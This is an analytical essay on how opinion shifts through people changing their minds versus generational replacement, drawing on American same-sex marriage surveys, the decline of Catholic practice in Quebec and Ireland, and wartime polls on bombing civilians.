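*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) used a panel of 1,378 adults who answered the same question in November 2008, October 2014 and February 2016. They could choose full marriage rights, civil unions only or no legal recognition. Support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points. Nobody joined the panel after 2008, so none of that rise came from new generations.

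Support in the GSS rose by about 20 points over the same eight years. If the two surveys are comparable, conversion accounts for 13 of those points, or 65%, which is close to the decompositions. The comparison is rough because the option of civil unions attracts some people who would choose marriage in a yes-or-no question. Still, it is reassuring that a panel and repeated cross-sections produce similar estimates.

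More people changed their answers than the net rise suggests, because some became less supportive. Between one wave of the panel and the next, 16% to 29% of members gave a different answer, mostly towards greater support. Among people who went from favouring no recognition to favouring full marriage rights, about nine in ten had chosen civil unions in between.

In 2013, Pew Research Center asked people directly whether they had changed their minds. Of all adults, 14% said they had come to support same-sex marriage, and at most 3% had moved the other way. The net gain was at least 11 points, compared with a total rise in support of 16 points since 2003. But this is weaker evidence than a panel survey, because some of the 14% may have changed their minds before 2003 and people often misremember what they used to think.

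Ekstam's *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan* seems at first to contradict all this. It uses GSS panels that each followed people for four years between 2006 and 2014. The correlation between people's first and last answers on same-sex marriage was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. Ekstam takes this stability as evidence that generational replacement mattered.

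But a correlation measures whether people keep their place relative to one another, so it would not change if everyone became more supportive by the same amount. In these panels, people mostly kept their order, yet average support rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 in four years.

Support for same-sex marriage also rose within generations. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, it rose after 2004 from 20% to 49% among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 45% to 78% among those born after 1980. The gap between the two generations was about as wide at the end as at the beginning.

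The pattern also appears in New Zealand. *Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders* reports that prejudice fell across generations there between 2014 and 2024. Earlier New Zealand research had found that older people were slower to change.

### What changed people's minds

Lee and Mutz also used the panel to test three explanations: more contact with gay people, declining religiosity and rising education. They measured changes within each person over time, so lasting differences between people, such as upbringing, could not produce the results. They also included a term for each survey wave, which absorbed any change that affected everyone alike.

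The data supported all three explanations. When people who had no gay friends or relatives they knew of came to know one, their predicted chance of supporting full marriage rights rose by just over 20 percentage points. It rose from 18.9% to 53.3% for someone who went from attending church more than once a week to never attending, and from 21.8% to 46.3% for someone who went from not finishing high school to having a bachelor's degree. But few people change that much in eight years, and together the measured changes in people's lives explained about 4 of the 13 points.

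#### Personal contact

Contact had the largest net effect of the three. Lee and Mutz conclude that gays and lesbians themselves were responsible for most of the rise in support, but their figures do not establish that. The share of panel members with gay friends or relatives rose from 64.0% to 71.3%. If 7.3% of people become 20 percentage points more likely to support same-sex marriage, overall support rises by only about 1.5 points. The true effect may be larger, because the survey asked only whether people had any gay friends or relatives. Someone who already had a gay friend would give the same answer after making a second one or after a brother came out.

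Contact with gay people had grown much faster before the panel began. In Newsweek polls that Rosenfeld analysed, the share of Americans with a gay friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. People who had one were more likely to support same-sex marriage than people of the same party, age, region and education who did not. Rosenfeld estimates that, other things being equal, having a gay friend would raise a person's chance of support from 35% to 53%.

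Contact with gay people may be a result of tolerance as well as a cause of it. Gay people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be sympathetic, and people who grow more tolerant may make more gay friends. Lee and Mutz tested a model that allowed for influence in both directions and still found that contact changed attitudes. They also found that 85% of people with new gay contacts lived in metropolitan areas, where someone is most likely to meet an openly gay person by chance. In Pew's survey, 32% of those who had changed their minds gave knowing someone gay as a reason, the most common reason given. The evidence for contact is better than for any other proposed cause, though it is unclear how much of the total rise in support contact explains.

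#### Signals from political leaders

The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993, an abrupt drop that a gradual rise in contact with gay people does not easily explain. Rosenfeld suggests that Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign helped cause it. Clinton promised to let gay people serve openly in the military, and in his televised speech accepting the Democratic nomination he spoke of them as part of a common America. No major-party nominee had done anything similar. Most Americans did not yet know anyone openly gay, so what politicians said may have influenced their views more than it would later.

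The timing fits, but Rosenfeld calls it suggestive, not proof. The GSS did not ask the question in 1992, so the fall could have begun before Clinton's campaign. Clinton later signed the law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, yet acceptance kept rising. So at most, the campaign started a change that other things sustained.

The AIDS epidemic is another possible cause of the shift, because it led many gay men to come out and organise politically. The share answering "always wrong" rose from 74% in 1980 to 77% in 1988, so any effect must have been delayed, perhaps because it worked through contact with openly gay people.

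Leaders' influence is less evident later on. Lee and Mutz checked whether Democrats and African Americans changed more than others, as they might have if Barack Obama's support for same-sex marriage had persuaded them. They also checked whether Catholics changed more, since Pope Francis had taken a softer line. They found no support for either idea. By then most people knew someone gay and had heard the arguments for years, which may have left leaders with less influence. The test also would not have detected an endorsement that moved everyone equally.

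#### A new way of presenting the issue

Campaigners for same-sex marriage increasingly presented it as a matter of love, commitment and equal rights, while opponents treated it as a matter of sin. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite experiments in which people became more accepting after reading arguments that gay rights need not be a religious question. This kind of reframing can change people's attitudes without changing their values, by leading them to apply a different value to the issue.

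Pew's figures suggest that some people did so. In 2013, 56% of Americans still said that same-sex marriage went against their religious beliefs, down only six points from ten years earlier, while support for same-sex marriage had risen by 16 points. Half of those who saw a conflict with their religion, or 28% of all adults, thought same-sex couples should have the same legal rights as other couples. Within this group, 46% favoured same-sex marriage and 44% opposed it. But the survey cannot show whether the new argument persuaded people or gave them a reason for a view they had already reached.

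Campaign spending probably does not explain the shift. According to Rosenfeld, the main organisations opposed to gay rights had more than ten times the revenue of the main gay rights groups in the early 1990s, and still had about three times as much in 2010.

#### Court rulings

Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage after a 2003 court ruling, and the Supreme Court extended it to the whole country in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015. In the GSS, support rose about as much between 2010 and 2014, before *Obergefell* (10.1 points), as between 2014 and 2018 (about 10.2 points). The ruling may have kept the rise going, but if it had changed many minds, support should have risen faster afterwards.

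Comparisons between states give mixed results. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite research in which people in states that legalized same-sex marriage were much more likely to become supportive than to turn against it. They also cite a study that found a backlash after the federal ruling in some states that had not legalized same-sex marriage themselves. Lee and Mutz found no extra change among people whose states had recently legalized it.

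Rulings may also have worked indirectly. After 2004 there were married same-sex couples in nearly every legislative district in Massachusetts, and campaigners introduced them to legislators, some of whom had never spoken to an openly gay person. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* adds that predictions of harm to other people's marriages and children became less credible as more places legalized same-sex marriage and no clear harm followed. Both effects would build up over years, and a before-and-after comparison would miss them. (A ruling can also change what people think others approve of, even if it does not change their own views.)

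### Whether people only changed their answers

All these surveys rely on what people say, and some people may have become reluctant to tell an interviewer that they disapprove. Psychologists have tried to get around this with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair images or words for a group with pleasant and unpleasant words. Someone who is faster when "gay" is paired with "unpleasant" than with "pleasant" has an implicit bias against gay people, whatever they say when asked. The score is harder to control than a survey answer.

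The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji track these scores among Americans who take the test online. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2019), they found that implicit bias against gay people fell by 33% between 2007 and 2016. Their 2022 update, based on more than seven million tests of six biases, found a 65% fall by 2020. Implicit racial bias fell by 26% over the same period, and bias against old or disabled people hardly changed.

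This makes it unlikely that the whole shift was a change in what people were willing to say. The evidence is not conclusive, because the test-takers are volunteers and psychologists disagree about how well the scores reflect a person's real attitudes. The test also measures feelings about gay people in general, not views on marriage law.

### How much of a decade's change can come from adults

About two-thirds to three-quarters of the change in support for same-sex marriage and acceptance of gay relationships since the early 1990s came from adults changing their minds. It is unusual for changed minds to account for so much. The Economist examined eight questions in the General Social Survey and found that the replacement of older generations by younger ones contributed more than changed minds on all but two, same-sex marriage and legalizing marijuana. On average, replacement had about twice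 the effect. For example, the share of Americans who wanted to ban communist books from public libraries fell from 42% in 1972 to about a quarter, although opinion within each generation hardly changed.

How comfortably people can discuss an issue may affect the balance between changed minds and generational replacement. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 survey questions in eight countries and found that opinion on the more sensitive subjects tended to change more through replacement. One possible reason is that people who avoid a subject seldom hear anything that would change their minds about it, but the comparison does not establish why.

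Generational replacement can produce only a limited change in a decade, so a faster shift requires more conversion. The average birth year in the GSS moves forward by about nine years per decade. Third Way found the widest generation gap in these studies, with support 0.8 points higher for each later year of birth. With that gap, replacement could add about 7 points in ten years (0.8 × 9). A ten-point shift in a decade could therefore come mostly from replacement, but a 30-point shift would need at least 23 points from conversion, or more than three-quarters.

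At the same rate, generational replacement supplies only about two points in three years, so almost all of any large shift over that period would have to come from people changing their minds. According to The Economist's figures, support for same-sex marriage rose by about 30 points within each generation in roughly fifteen years, or 20 points a decade.

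## The loss of religious practice in Quebec and Ireland

Weekly churchgoing among Quebec's Catholics fell by 20 points in five years, from 85% in 1965 to 65% in 1970. Support for same-sex marriage within American generations typically rose by half as many points in five years. Ireland, where nearly everyone was also Catholic, has lost most of its churchgoers too, but over half a century.

People can stop going to Mass without changing their beliefs, their moral views or what they call themselves. In Quebec and Ireland, attendance and these other things changed at different times, some of them decades apart. Attendance was falling in Quebec in 1970, but less else had changed than the decline suggested. Ireland voted to legalise divorce in 1995, which would have surprised anyone who had judged the country by its high attendance five years earlier.

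### Quebec after 1960

For most of Quebec's history, the Catholic Church did much of what governments do elsewhere, including running most of the province's schools and hospitals (Faith Today, *Secularization in la Belle Province*, 2017). French Canadians' trade unions, cooperatives and farmers' associations were also openly Catholic, because almost all French Canadians were Catholic (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Laïcité au Québec*).

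After the 1960 provincial election, a new Liberal government began the reforms known as the Quiet Revolution. Quebec introduced public hospital insurance in 1961 and created a ministry of education in 1964. By the early 1970s, the government had taken over hospitals and social services too.

Pinto's *The Decline of Devotion* cites polls in which 88% of Quebec's Catholics went to Mass every week in 1957 and 85% in 1965, but only 65% by 1970. If these were national polls of 1,000 Canadians, each would have included only about 250 Quebec Catholics, and the margin of error for the difference between two polls would be about seven points. The true fall between 1965 and 1970 would then probably be between 13 and 27 points, and even 13 points in five years is very fast.

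Young people reaching adulthood cannot explain most of the fall in weekly Mass attendance between 1965 and 1970. Suppose that a seventh of adults in 1970 had come of age since 1965, a generous allowance for the baby boom, and that 31% of them went to Mass, the later figure for baby boomers. If everyone else had kept attending at the 1965 rate of 85%, attendance in 1970 would have been 6/7 × 85 + 1/7 × 31 = 77%. The other 12 points of the fall would have to come from people who were already adults in 1965 and stopped going every week.

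*La religion à la carte au Québec* (Bibby and Archambault, 2008) reports on the later decline, using postal surveys that the sociologist Reginald Bibby ran every five years from 1975 to 2005. The table shows the share of Catholics who said they went to Mass at least once a month, a looser standard than weekly attendance.

| | 1975 | 1990 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quebec, born before 1946 | 59% | 58% | 53% |
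| Quebec, born 1946–1965 | 31% | 23% | 12% |
| Quebec, born after 1965 | – | 23% | 16% |
| All Quebec Catholics | 51% | 39% | 24% |
| Catholics elsewhere in Canada | 62% | 48% | 53% |

Quebecers born before 1946 who still went to Mass in 1975 mostly kept going, but there were fewer of them each year. The averages imply that this generation made up about 70% of Quebec's Catholic adults in 1975 and only about a quarter in 2005. If attendance had stayed at 59% in this generation and 31% among everyone younger, overall attendance would still have dropped from 51% to about 38%. So roughly half of the fall came from generational replacement. The rest came from baby boomers who stopped going and from a younger generation that went even less than the boomers had in 1975.

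Birth rates in Quebec fell at about the same time as church attendance. Women had an average of nearly four children in the late 1950s and fewer than two by the early 1970s, although the Church forbade artificial contraception. Births also fell steeply in the rest of Canada, where most people were not Catholic, which weakens the evidence that Quebec's decline reflected a break with the Church. Marriage changed later than birth rates, but the change was larger. Around 1960, fewer than 5% of births were to unmarried parents, compared with more than 60% by the 2010s, a far higher share than in the rest of Canada.

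### What Quebec's Catholics kept

While attendance collapsed, most Quebecers went on calling themselves Catholic. The share was 88% in 1961, 87% in 1971 and 83% in 2001, according to census figures in Bibby and Archambault. When Bibby asked in 2000 whether people were open to switching to a different religious tradition, 97% of the Quebec Catholics who did not go to Mass weekly said no.

Many also kept their beliefs. Among Quebec Catholics who attended less than once a month in 2005, 89% believed in God, 74% in life after death and 71% in the divinity of Jesus. Only 39% prayed every week, compared with 88% of those who attended more often. Most had gone to the Church for a baptism and a wedding, and two-thirds expected to do so for a funeral.

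Quebec Catholics' moral attitudes were far from Church teaching. Of those who attended services less than monthly, 94% approved of contraception, 90% of unmarried couples having children and 63% of same-sex marriage. The corresponding figures for Canadians outside Quebec were 91%, 50% and 46%. Even among Quebec Catholics who attended at least monthly, 84% approved of contraception and 80% of sex outside marriage, but only 15% approved of same-sex marriage. Abortion was an exception, with only 35% of the infrequent attenders approving of it for any reason, compared with 45% outside Quebec.

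Bibby's survey also asked about values in the strict sense. Forgiveness was very important to 53% of infrequent attenders in Quebec, 69% of regular attenders there and 80% of people outside Quebec. Concern for others followed the same order, at 57%, 67% and 79%. A single survey cannot show that Quebecers cared less about forgiveness once they stopped going to Mass. People who value forgiveness may be more likely to keep going, and French and English speakers may use the scale differently. The Quebec sample was also small, at 378 people, of whom fewer than a hundred were regular attenders.

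Bibby and Archambault argue that people still wanted religion but the Church had failed to offer what they wanted. When asked whether they would become more involved if they were sure it would benefit them or their family, 63% of the infrequent attenders answered "yes" or "maybe". On this view, the Church could recover by drawing on the people who still identified as Catholic. It has not done this so far. In the 2021 census only about 54% of Quebecers called themselves Catholic, so identification also fell steeply, some forty years after attendance did.

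The same order appears in other countries. According to the blog post *New paper describes three stages of religious decline* (2025), people first give up the parts of religion that take time and money, such as attending services. They then lose beliefs that nobody reinforces any more, and they give up the label last, because keeping it requires nothing of them. If this is right, the fact that people still identify with a culture is weak evidence that the culture is intact.

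Some of the laws governing Quebec changed before most people there stopped going to Sunday Mass, and others changed long after. The Canadian parliament legalized contraception and homosexual acts in 1969, but Quebec's school boards remained officially Catholic or Protestant until 1998.

### Ireland's longer decline

In 1973–74, 91% of people in Ireland went to Mass every week, according to the Irish news site The Journal. The figure was about 82% in the 1980s, according to ORELA, a Belgian research centre on religion. Faith Survey's *Irish Census (2022)* reports 81% for 1990 and, from a poll by the broadcaster RTÉ, 48% for 2006. The Journal reports 36% for 2008. The European Social Survey, which interviews random samples face to face, also found 36% in its 2016 round, according to Church Times' *Irish are still regular churchgoers* (2017).

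The fall from 48% to 36% between 2006 and 2008 is suspiciously steep, given that the figure then stayed the same for eight years. The two numbers come from different surveys, and differences in method probably explain part of the gap. The evidence for the long decline doesn't depend on either number.

In Ireland, as in Quebec, some religious beliefs persisted as practice declined. The Journal reports that between the surveys of 1973–74 and 2008, belief in hell hardly changed, from 51% to 50%, and belief in life after death rose from 65% to 75%. Weekly attendance fell by 55 percentage points over the same period.

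In Ireland, Catholic identity began to fall sooner after attendance did than it had in Quebec. In the European Social Survey, 83% of Irish adults called themselves Catholic in 2005 and 52% in 2020–22, according to Zeale's *Report suggests secularization in Ireland may be slowing*. The census gives a higher figure, 69% in 2022. One person often fills in the census form for a whole household, including children, and is simply asked for each person's religion. Adults in the European Social Survey are first asked whether they consider themselves as belonging to a religion at all, which makes it easier to say no.

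The most recent results, from interviews between June 2023 and January 2024, put weekly attendance at 23% of all adults and about 32% of Catholics, according to RTÉ's *Irish Catholics among Europe's 'more practising'*. The rate among Catholics rises when people who never go to Mass stop calling themselves Catholic, even if nobody goes more often. In 1973 the choice between the two measures made little difference, because almost everyone was Catholic.

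That survey also recorded a small recovery. The share of adults calling themselves Catholic rose from 52% to 59%. Weekly Mass attendance among Catholics aged 16 to 29, which had fallen from 41% in 2002 to 7%, rose to 17%. The Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference's *Turning the Tide?* (2026) describes a "strong 'uptick'" that is clearest among the young. The survey interviewed about 2,000 adults, so it probably included fewer than 200 Catholics under 30. The margin of error for a difference between samples of that size is around seven points, which the ten-point rise only just exceeds. Attendance among Catholics overall did not rise.

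Immigration may also explain some of the rise in identification. The share of Ireland's Catholics who were born abroad grew from 6% in 2002–03 to 18% in 2023–24, RTÉ reports. The next round may not settle the matter, because it changes the method. According to ESS Ireland, it combines interviews with questionnaires that people fill in themselves.

Church records show no recovery yet. Baptisms on the island of Ireland fell by 30% between 2015 and 2025, according to diocesan figures in The Irish Times' *Dramatic drop in Catholic baptisms across island of Ireland* (2026). Births also fell, so the share of babies baptized fell by less than 30%.

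### Why church counts and polls disagree

A 2012 poll found that 34% of Catholics in the Republic of Ireland and 25% in Dublin went to Mass at least once a week. The Irish Times' *'People's experience of church and the method of belonging'* pointed out that the Dublin figure did not match the archdiocese's numbers. Faith Survey gives 14% for the Dublin area in 2011.

The gap between polls and headcounts can arise without anyone lying outright, because people who think of themselves as weekly churchgoers tend to say so even if they often miss a week. If a quarter of Dublin's Catholics call themselves weekly churchgoers but each goes on 56% of Sundays, a count on any given Sunday will find 14% of the city's Catholics in church. Churches and pollsters also divide by different totals. A diocese may compare the people in its pews with everyone the census lists as Catholic, including small children,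 whereas a poll covers only adults who call themselves Catholic and agreed to be questioned. Churchgoers may also be more willing to agree.

The meaning of an answer can change too. Bibby and Archambault cite the sociologist Paul-André Turcotte, who noticed that "regular" practice in Quebec meant every Sunday in the 1960s and later meant two to four times a month.

Polls can overstate the fall in attendance, because people feel less pressure to exaggerate as churchgoing stops being expected. The trend would still be right if people always exaggerated by the same amount, but a Quebecer who skipped Mass had more reason to hide it in 1965 than in 1970. If 10 of the 85 points in 1965 were exaggeration, and 5 of the 65 in 1970, the real fall would be 15 points instead of 20.

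Church records show that the decline in Quebec was not just people becoming more honest about how little they practiced their religion. According to Pinto, bishops in Quebec ordained 127 priests in 1963, the peak year, and 17 in 1988. The number of diocesan priests fell from about 8,800 in 1966 to 2,700 in 2005.

### The two declines on one scale

Attendance in Quebec fell from 85% in 1965 to 65% in 1970. On the log-odds scale, this is a fall from 1.73 to 0.62, which is 1.11 in five years, or 0.22 a year. The other entries in the table use the same calculation.

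| | Start and end | Log-odds per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quebec Catholics, weekly Mass, 1957–1965 | 88% to 85% | 0.03 |
| Quebec Catholics, weekly Mass, 1965–1970 | 85% to 65% | 0.22 |
| Quebec Catholics, monthly Mass, 1975–2005 | 51% to 24% | 0.04 |
| Ireland, weekly attendance, 1973–1990 | 91% to 81% | 0.05 |
| Ireland, weekly attendance, 1990–2006 | 81% to 48% | 0.10 |
| Ireland, weekly attendance, 2016–2022 | 36% to 21% | 0.12 |
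| Quebec, Catholic identity, 1961–2001 | 88% to 83% | 0.01 |
| Quebec, Catholic identity, 2001–2021 | 83% to 54% | 0.07 |
| Ireland, Catholic identity, 2005–2021 | 83% to 52% | 0.09 |

The rate for Ireland as a whole between 1973 and 2008 is 0.083, almost the same as the 0.086 for American support for same-sex marriage, calculated in the same way from the first and last surveys. Religious practice in Quebec fell more than two and a half times as fast in the late 1960s. The Quebec rate comes from two small polls, so sampling error could put it anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.31, but even 0.14 is above the 99th percentile for American attitudes.

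Quebec could not have kept up this pace for long without running out of churchgoers. At 0.22 a year, weekly attendance would have fallen to 17% by 1980. The lower rate after 1975 suggests that the people most willing to leave had left early. Ireland's most recent fall may partly reflect the pandemic, since many people had got out of the habit of attending by 2022, when the latest figure was recorded. But the magazine America gives 27% for 2020, so part of the fall had probably happened by then.

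### The Irish referendums

Ireland cannot change its constitution without a referendum, so its voters have decided several moral questions directly. The results are a useful check on polls because voters have no interviewer to please. The table gives the share who voted for the more permissive side.

| Referendum | Permissive vote | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion ban added, 1983 | 33.1% | 54% |
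| Abortion ban removed, 2018 | 66.4% | 64% |
| Divorce, 1986 | 36.5% | 61% |
| Divorce, 1995 | 50.3% | 62% |
| Divorce made easier, 2019 | 82.1% | 51% |
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | 62.1% | 61% |
| Family no longer based only on marriage, 2024 | 32.3% | 44% |
| Wording on mothers' duties in the home replaced, 2024 | 26.1% | 44% |

Ireland's vote on abortion almost exactly reversed between 1983 and 2018, a rate of 0.040, which is half the speed at which Irish people stopped going to Mass. New generations probably account for much of the change, since the youngest voters of 1983 were 53 by 2018. On divorce, the rate was 0.063 both from 1986 to 1995 and from 1995 to 2019, although the 2019 vote was only about easing the conditions for divorce, which was already legal.

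Support for divorce in Ireland's referendums rose 14 points between 1986 and 1995, too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. If a sixth of the voters were new, and 50 points more favourable to divorce than the voters they replaced, they would have added about 8 points. The other 6 would have come from people who switched their vote or from a change in who turned out. Some people may have switched without changing their view of divorce. Opponents had warned in 1986 that wives would lose their homes and income, and the government passed laws to protect them before the second vote.

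Church attendance usually falls before moral attitudes change, but in Ireland attitudes had moved away from the bishops' teaching well before attendance collapsed. Weekly attendance was 81% in 1990, and most people were probably still going in 1995, when half the voters chose to legalize divorce against the Church's advice. Many of those voters must still have been attending Mass, like the regular churchgoers in Quebec who approved of contraception.

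Irish opinion on divorce changed more gradually than the law. Divorce stayed illegal while support for it rose by 14 points, then became legal after a referendum passed by about 9,000 votes. Judging by the law alone, the whole change would seem to have happened in 1995.

The defeat of Ireland's family and care amendments in 2024 is better explained by what the amendments said than by a conservative reversal. The family amendment would have extended constitutional protection to "durable relationships", a term it did not define. Critics of the care amendment, including some disability campaigners, said that it gave carers and disabled people no firm right to support. A liberal voter could reject both. If the 62% vote for same-sex marriage in 2015 and the 32% vote for the family amendment in 2024 had measured the same attitude, opinion would have moved back at 0.14 log-odds a year, faster than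 it has ever moved forward. Referendums have the same problem as polls with changed wording, so a vote on one text is weak evidence of a shift in values.

### Modernization and schooling

The oldest explanation for religious decline is that modernization makes people need religion less as they become richer, better educated and more secure. Franck and Iannaccone contrast this secularization hypothesis with the religion-market model, in which participation depends mainly on what churches supply. Bibby makes the second kind of argument about Quebec.

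Some of the best evidence that modernization causes religious decline comes from Canada. *The Effect of Education on Religion* isolates the effect of schooling by using laws that forced some Canadians to stay in school longer than others. One more year of education made people four percentage points less likely to identify with any religion. Rising education could therefore explain most of the growth in the number of Canadians with no religion.

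But education cannot explain Quebec's fall in attendance between 1965 and 1970. If an extra year of schooling had the same effect on weekly Mass attendance as on religious identity, a 20-point drop would require the average adult to gain five years of education in five years, and most adults had already left school. Education better explains the slow loss of religious identity as each new generation grew up.

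Worldwide, economic growth is only weakly linked to falling church attendance. *Looking Backward* (Barro, Dewitte and Iannaccone, 2025) estimates that monthly attendance in rich northern countries fell from about 55% after the Second World War to 28% in 2010. In Africa, Latin America and most of Asia it hardly changed, even though many of those countries grew quickly. Ireland's economy boomed in the same years that attendance fell fastest, but so much else happened then that the timing is weak evidence that growth caused the decline.

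### The Second Vatican Council

Between 1962 and 1965, Catholic bishops from around the world met in Rome for the Second Vatican Council, or Vatican II. They let priests say Mass in local languages instead of Latin, recognized Protestant denominations as churches and dropped rules such as eating fish on Fridays. They wanted to modernize the Church, but many people have blamed them for the decline in attendance.

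Barro and colleagues tested this by reconstructing church attendance in 66 countries. Few countries polled people about attendance before 1980, so the researchers used later surveys that asked more than 200,000 people how often their parents had gone to services when the respondents were children. An 80-year-old questioned in 1991 could describe the early 1920s. Where the reconstructed figures overlap with surveys taken at the time, the correlation is 0.93, although the reconstructed figures are about four points higher.

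They then compared countries where at least half the population was Catholic in 1900 with all the others. In simplified form, their equation is

attendance = country effect + decade effect + controls + μ(k)

where μ(k) applies only to Catholic countries and k is the number of decades since the council. The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, and the decade effect absorbs anything that happened everywhere at once. The controls include schooling, economic growth and Communist rule. That leaves μ(k) as the extra change in Catholic countries, compared with the decade before the council ended.

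Before the Second Vatican Council, religious attendance in Catholic countries followed no distinct trend. Afterwards, it fell by about four percentage points a decade relative to other countries. The decline was similar relative to other Christian countries alone. Robert Barro puts the total relative decline by 2010 at about 20 points, according to Harvard Gazette's *Data bolsters theory about plunging Catholic Mass attendance*.

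This is good evidence that something specific to Catholicism happened after 1965, but weaker evidence about what it was. The priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley put most of the blame on Pope Paul VI's 1968 decision to uphold the ban on contraception against the advice of his own commission. An event study with decade-long intervals cannot separate the effects of that decision from those of the council.

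Measuring the decline in percentage points may also make Catholic countries look more unusual than they were. Monthly attendance in Scandinavia had already fallen to 10–15% by the 1970s, and at that level the same change in log-odds produces a much smaller percentage-point drop than in most Catholic countries.

A fall of four points a decade is far too small to account for Quebec. Catholics in the United States heard the same announcements, but their weekly attendance fell more slowly, from 68% in 1966 to 52% in 1978, according to a study by Hout and Greeley that Barro and colleagues cite. In log-odds, that is a fall of 0.056 a year, a quarter of Quebec's rate. In Bibby's surveys, Catholics elsewhere in Canada were also much more likely than Quebecers to keep attending. The council doesn't explain the timing in Ireland either, where 91% still went to Mass eight years after it ended. The council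 may well have weakened the habit everywhere, but how quickly people gave it up depended on local conditions.

### The clerical scandals

Many people in Ireland blame Church scandals for the decline. The first big one came in 1992, when newspapers revealed that Bishop Eamonn Casey had a son. In 1994 a court in Belfast jailed the priest Brendan Smyth for abusing children, and the delay in extraditing him from the Republic helped bring down the Irish government. Two official reports in 2009 described decades of abuse in Church-run institutions and the concealment of abuse in the Dublin archdiocese.

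Attendance had already fallen from 91% to 81% before the scandals. After 1990 it fell twice as fast in log-odds, as one would expect if the scandals did serious damage. But the surveys show no further drop after the reports of 2009, with attendance at 36% in both 2008 and 2016. Perhaps the people whom the scandals could drive away had already left. The scandals probably sped up a decline that had already begun, though no study here separates their effect from that of the economic boom.

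Quebec's steepest fall in weekly Mass attendance came about two decades before abuse by clergy became a major public issue in Canada, so a society can abandon weekly Mass very quickly without a scandal.

### Feedback between institutions and belief

The Church ran more of public life in Quebec than in Catholic communities elsewhere in North America. Tremblay-Auger (2024), in *Institutions and Rapid Religious Reversals*, argues that this is why religious practice fell so fast. Religious schools and hospitals made people more religious, and religious voters supported policies that kept those institutions religious. He calls this a political multiplier. It kept religion strong, but after a shock it could speed religion's decline instead.

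Simple arithmetic shows how much difference such feedback can make. (This is an illustration, not Tremblay-Auger's own model.) Suppose some event lowers religious practice by 5 points. Voters who are now less religious accept reforms that lower practice again, by a fraction f of the first fall. That second fall leads to a third, and so on:

total fall = 5 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 5 / (1 − f)

The total is about 6 points if f is 0.2 and 20 points if f is 0.75. The same shock can therefore have a small effect in Ontario and a very large one in Quebec. If f reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and practice keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it.

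Tremblay-Auger traces the original shock to the 1950s, when the Church could not recruit enough people to staff its welfare system and Quebec received little federal money. The state then took over hospital funding and schooling between 1961 and 1964, and the polls that Pinto cites show attendance falling only after 1965. This timing fits Tremblay-Auger's explanation, but it fits the Second Vatican Council equally well as a cause, because the council ended in 1965. Both may have contributed, with the council affecting all Catholics and Quebec's institutions amplifying its effect there.

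Few people had to be hostile to religion for this feedback to occur. According to Pinto, many of the new officials had learned to organize in Catholic Action, a movement of lay Catholics. Priests and nuns also left their orders for jobs in the growing public services. People who wanted to serve God through better schools and hospitals helped to remove them from the Church's control.

Former Communist countries offer a partial test of whether a decline in religious practice can reverse. Their governments suppressed religious institutions for decades, until the early 1990s. *Looking Backward* finds no systematic recovery in attendance among adults afterwards, which suggests that institutions are not all that matters. Mainly Orthodox countries gained about ten points, but others gained nothing, and in Slovakia monthly attendance fell from 46% in 1990 to 27% in 2010. This is consistent with a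 loop that can hold a society at a low level of practice as well as at a high one, since parents who do not go to church rarely raise children who do, even where the law allows it.

Ireland fits the theory less well. The Catholic Church still controls nearly nine in ten of the Republic's primary schools, yet weekly attendance has fallen from 91% to 23%, so a large decline doesn't require the Church to lose control of institutions. Losing control may still affect the speed of decline, since attendance took more than fifteen years after 1973 to fall ten points in Ireland but fell twenty points in five years in Quebec. Two societies are too few to establish this. Tremblay-Auger's comparison of Quebec with the rest of Canada, which draws on 80 historical polls, is stronger evidence than the contrast with Ireland.

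## What war did to moral attitudes

Wars seem able to reverse moral opinion. In April 1938, 90% of Americans said all nations should agree not to bomb women and children in cities. In August 1945, 85% approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. In Ukraine, the share of people with negative attitudes to LGBT people fell from about 60% in 2016 to 32% in 2024, and much of the fall appears to date from the months around Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. But war also changes the situations people are judging, so they may answer differently even if their values haven't changed.

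### New values and new situations

Suppose someone will accept at most two enemy civilian deaths for each soldier an air raid saves on their own side. They approve of a raid that they believe will kill 200,000 civilians and save 500,000 soldiers. Years later, they condemn a raid that will kill 10,000 civilians and save 100 soldiers. Polls would show this person turning against the bombing of civilians, but their values would not have changed, because they applied the same limit of two both times.

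Researchers have several ways to tell whether people's values changed or only their situation did. They can repeat a question that names the same act and the same victims. They can run an experiment that presents people today with the old situation as a hypothetical and see whether they give the old answers. They can also wait for the emergency to end, because a view that outlasts it is more likely to reflect a changed value.

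### What people approved during the Second World War

The American questions of 1938 and 1945 were very different. The 1938 question came when the United States was at peace, and was about a rule for all nations that would have protected American women and children too. The 1945 question was about a single act that the respondents' own country had already carried out against an enemy that had attacked it, and the wording did not mention women and children.

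Gallup dates the 1945 poll to 24–29 August, after Japan's emperor had announced the surrender, so many respondents probably believed that the bombs had ended the war. (*Defeating Death Only with Death*, a History News Network extract from a book by the historian Cormac Ó Gráda, dates it to 8 August, before the surrender.) Someone could sincerely want every nation to give up bombing cities and still approve of their own side doing it after Germany and Japan had done it first. The two polls therefore can't show that Americans abandoned a value in seven years.

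*Moral Character or Character of War?* (Valentino, 2016) reports that in a September 1945 Roper poll, 54% of respondents thought the United States was right to use the two bombs on cities as it did. Another 23% wished it had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender. Only 14% would have dropped the first bomb on an unpopulated area as a warning, and 5% would have used none.

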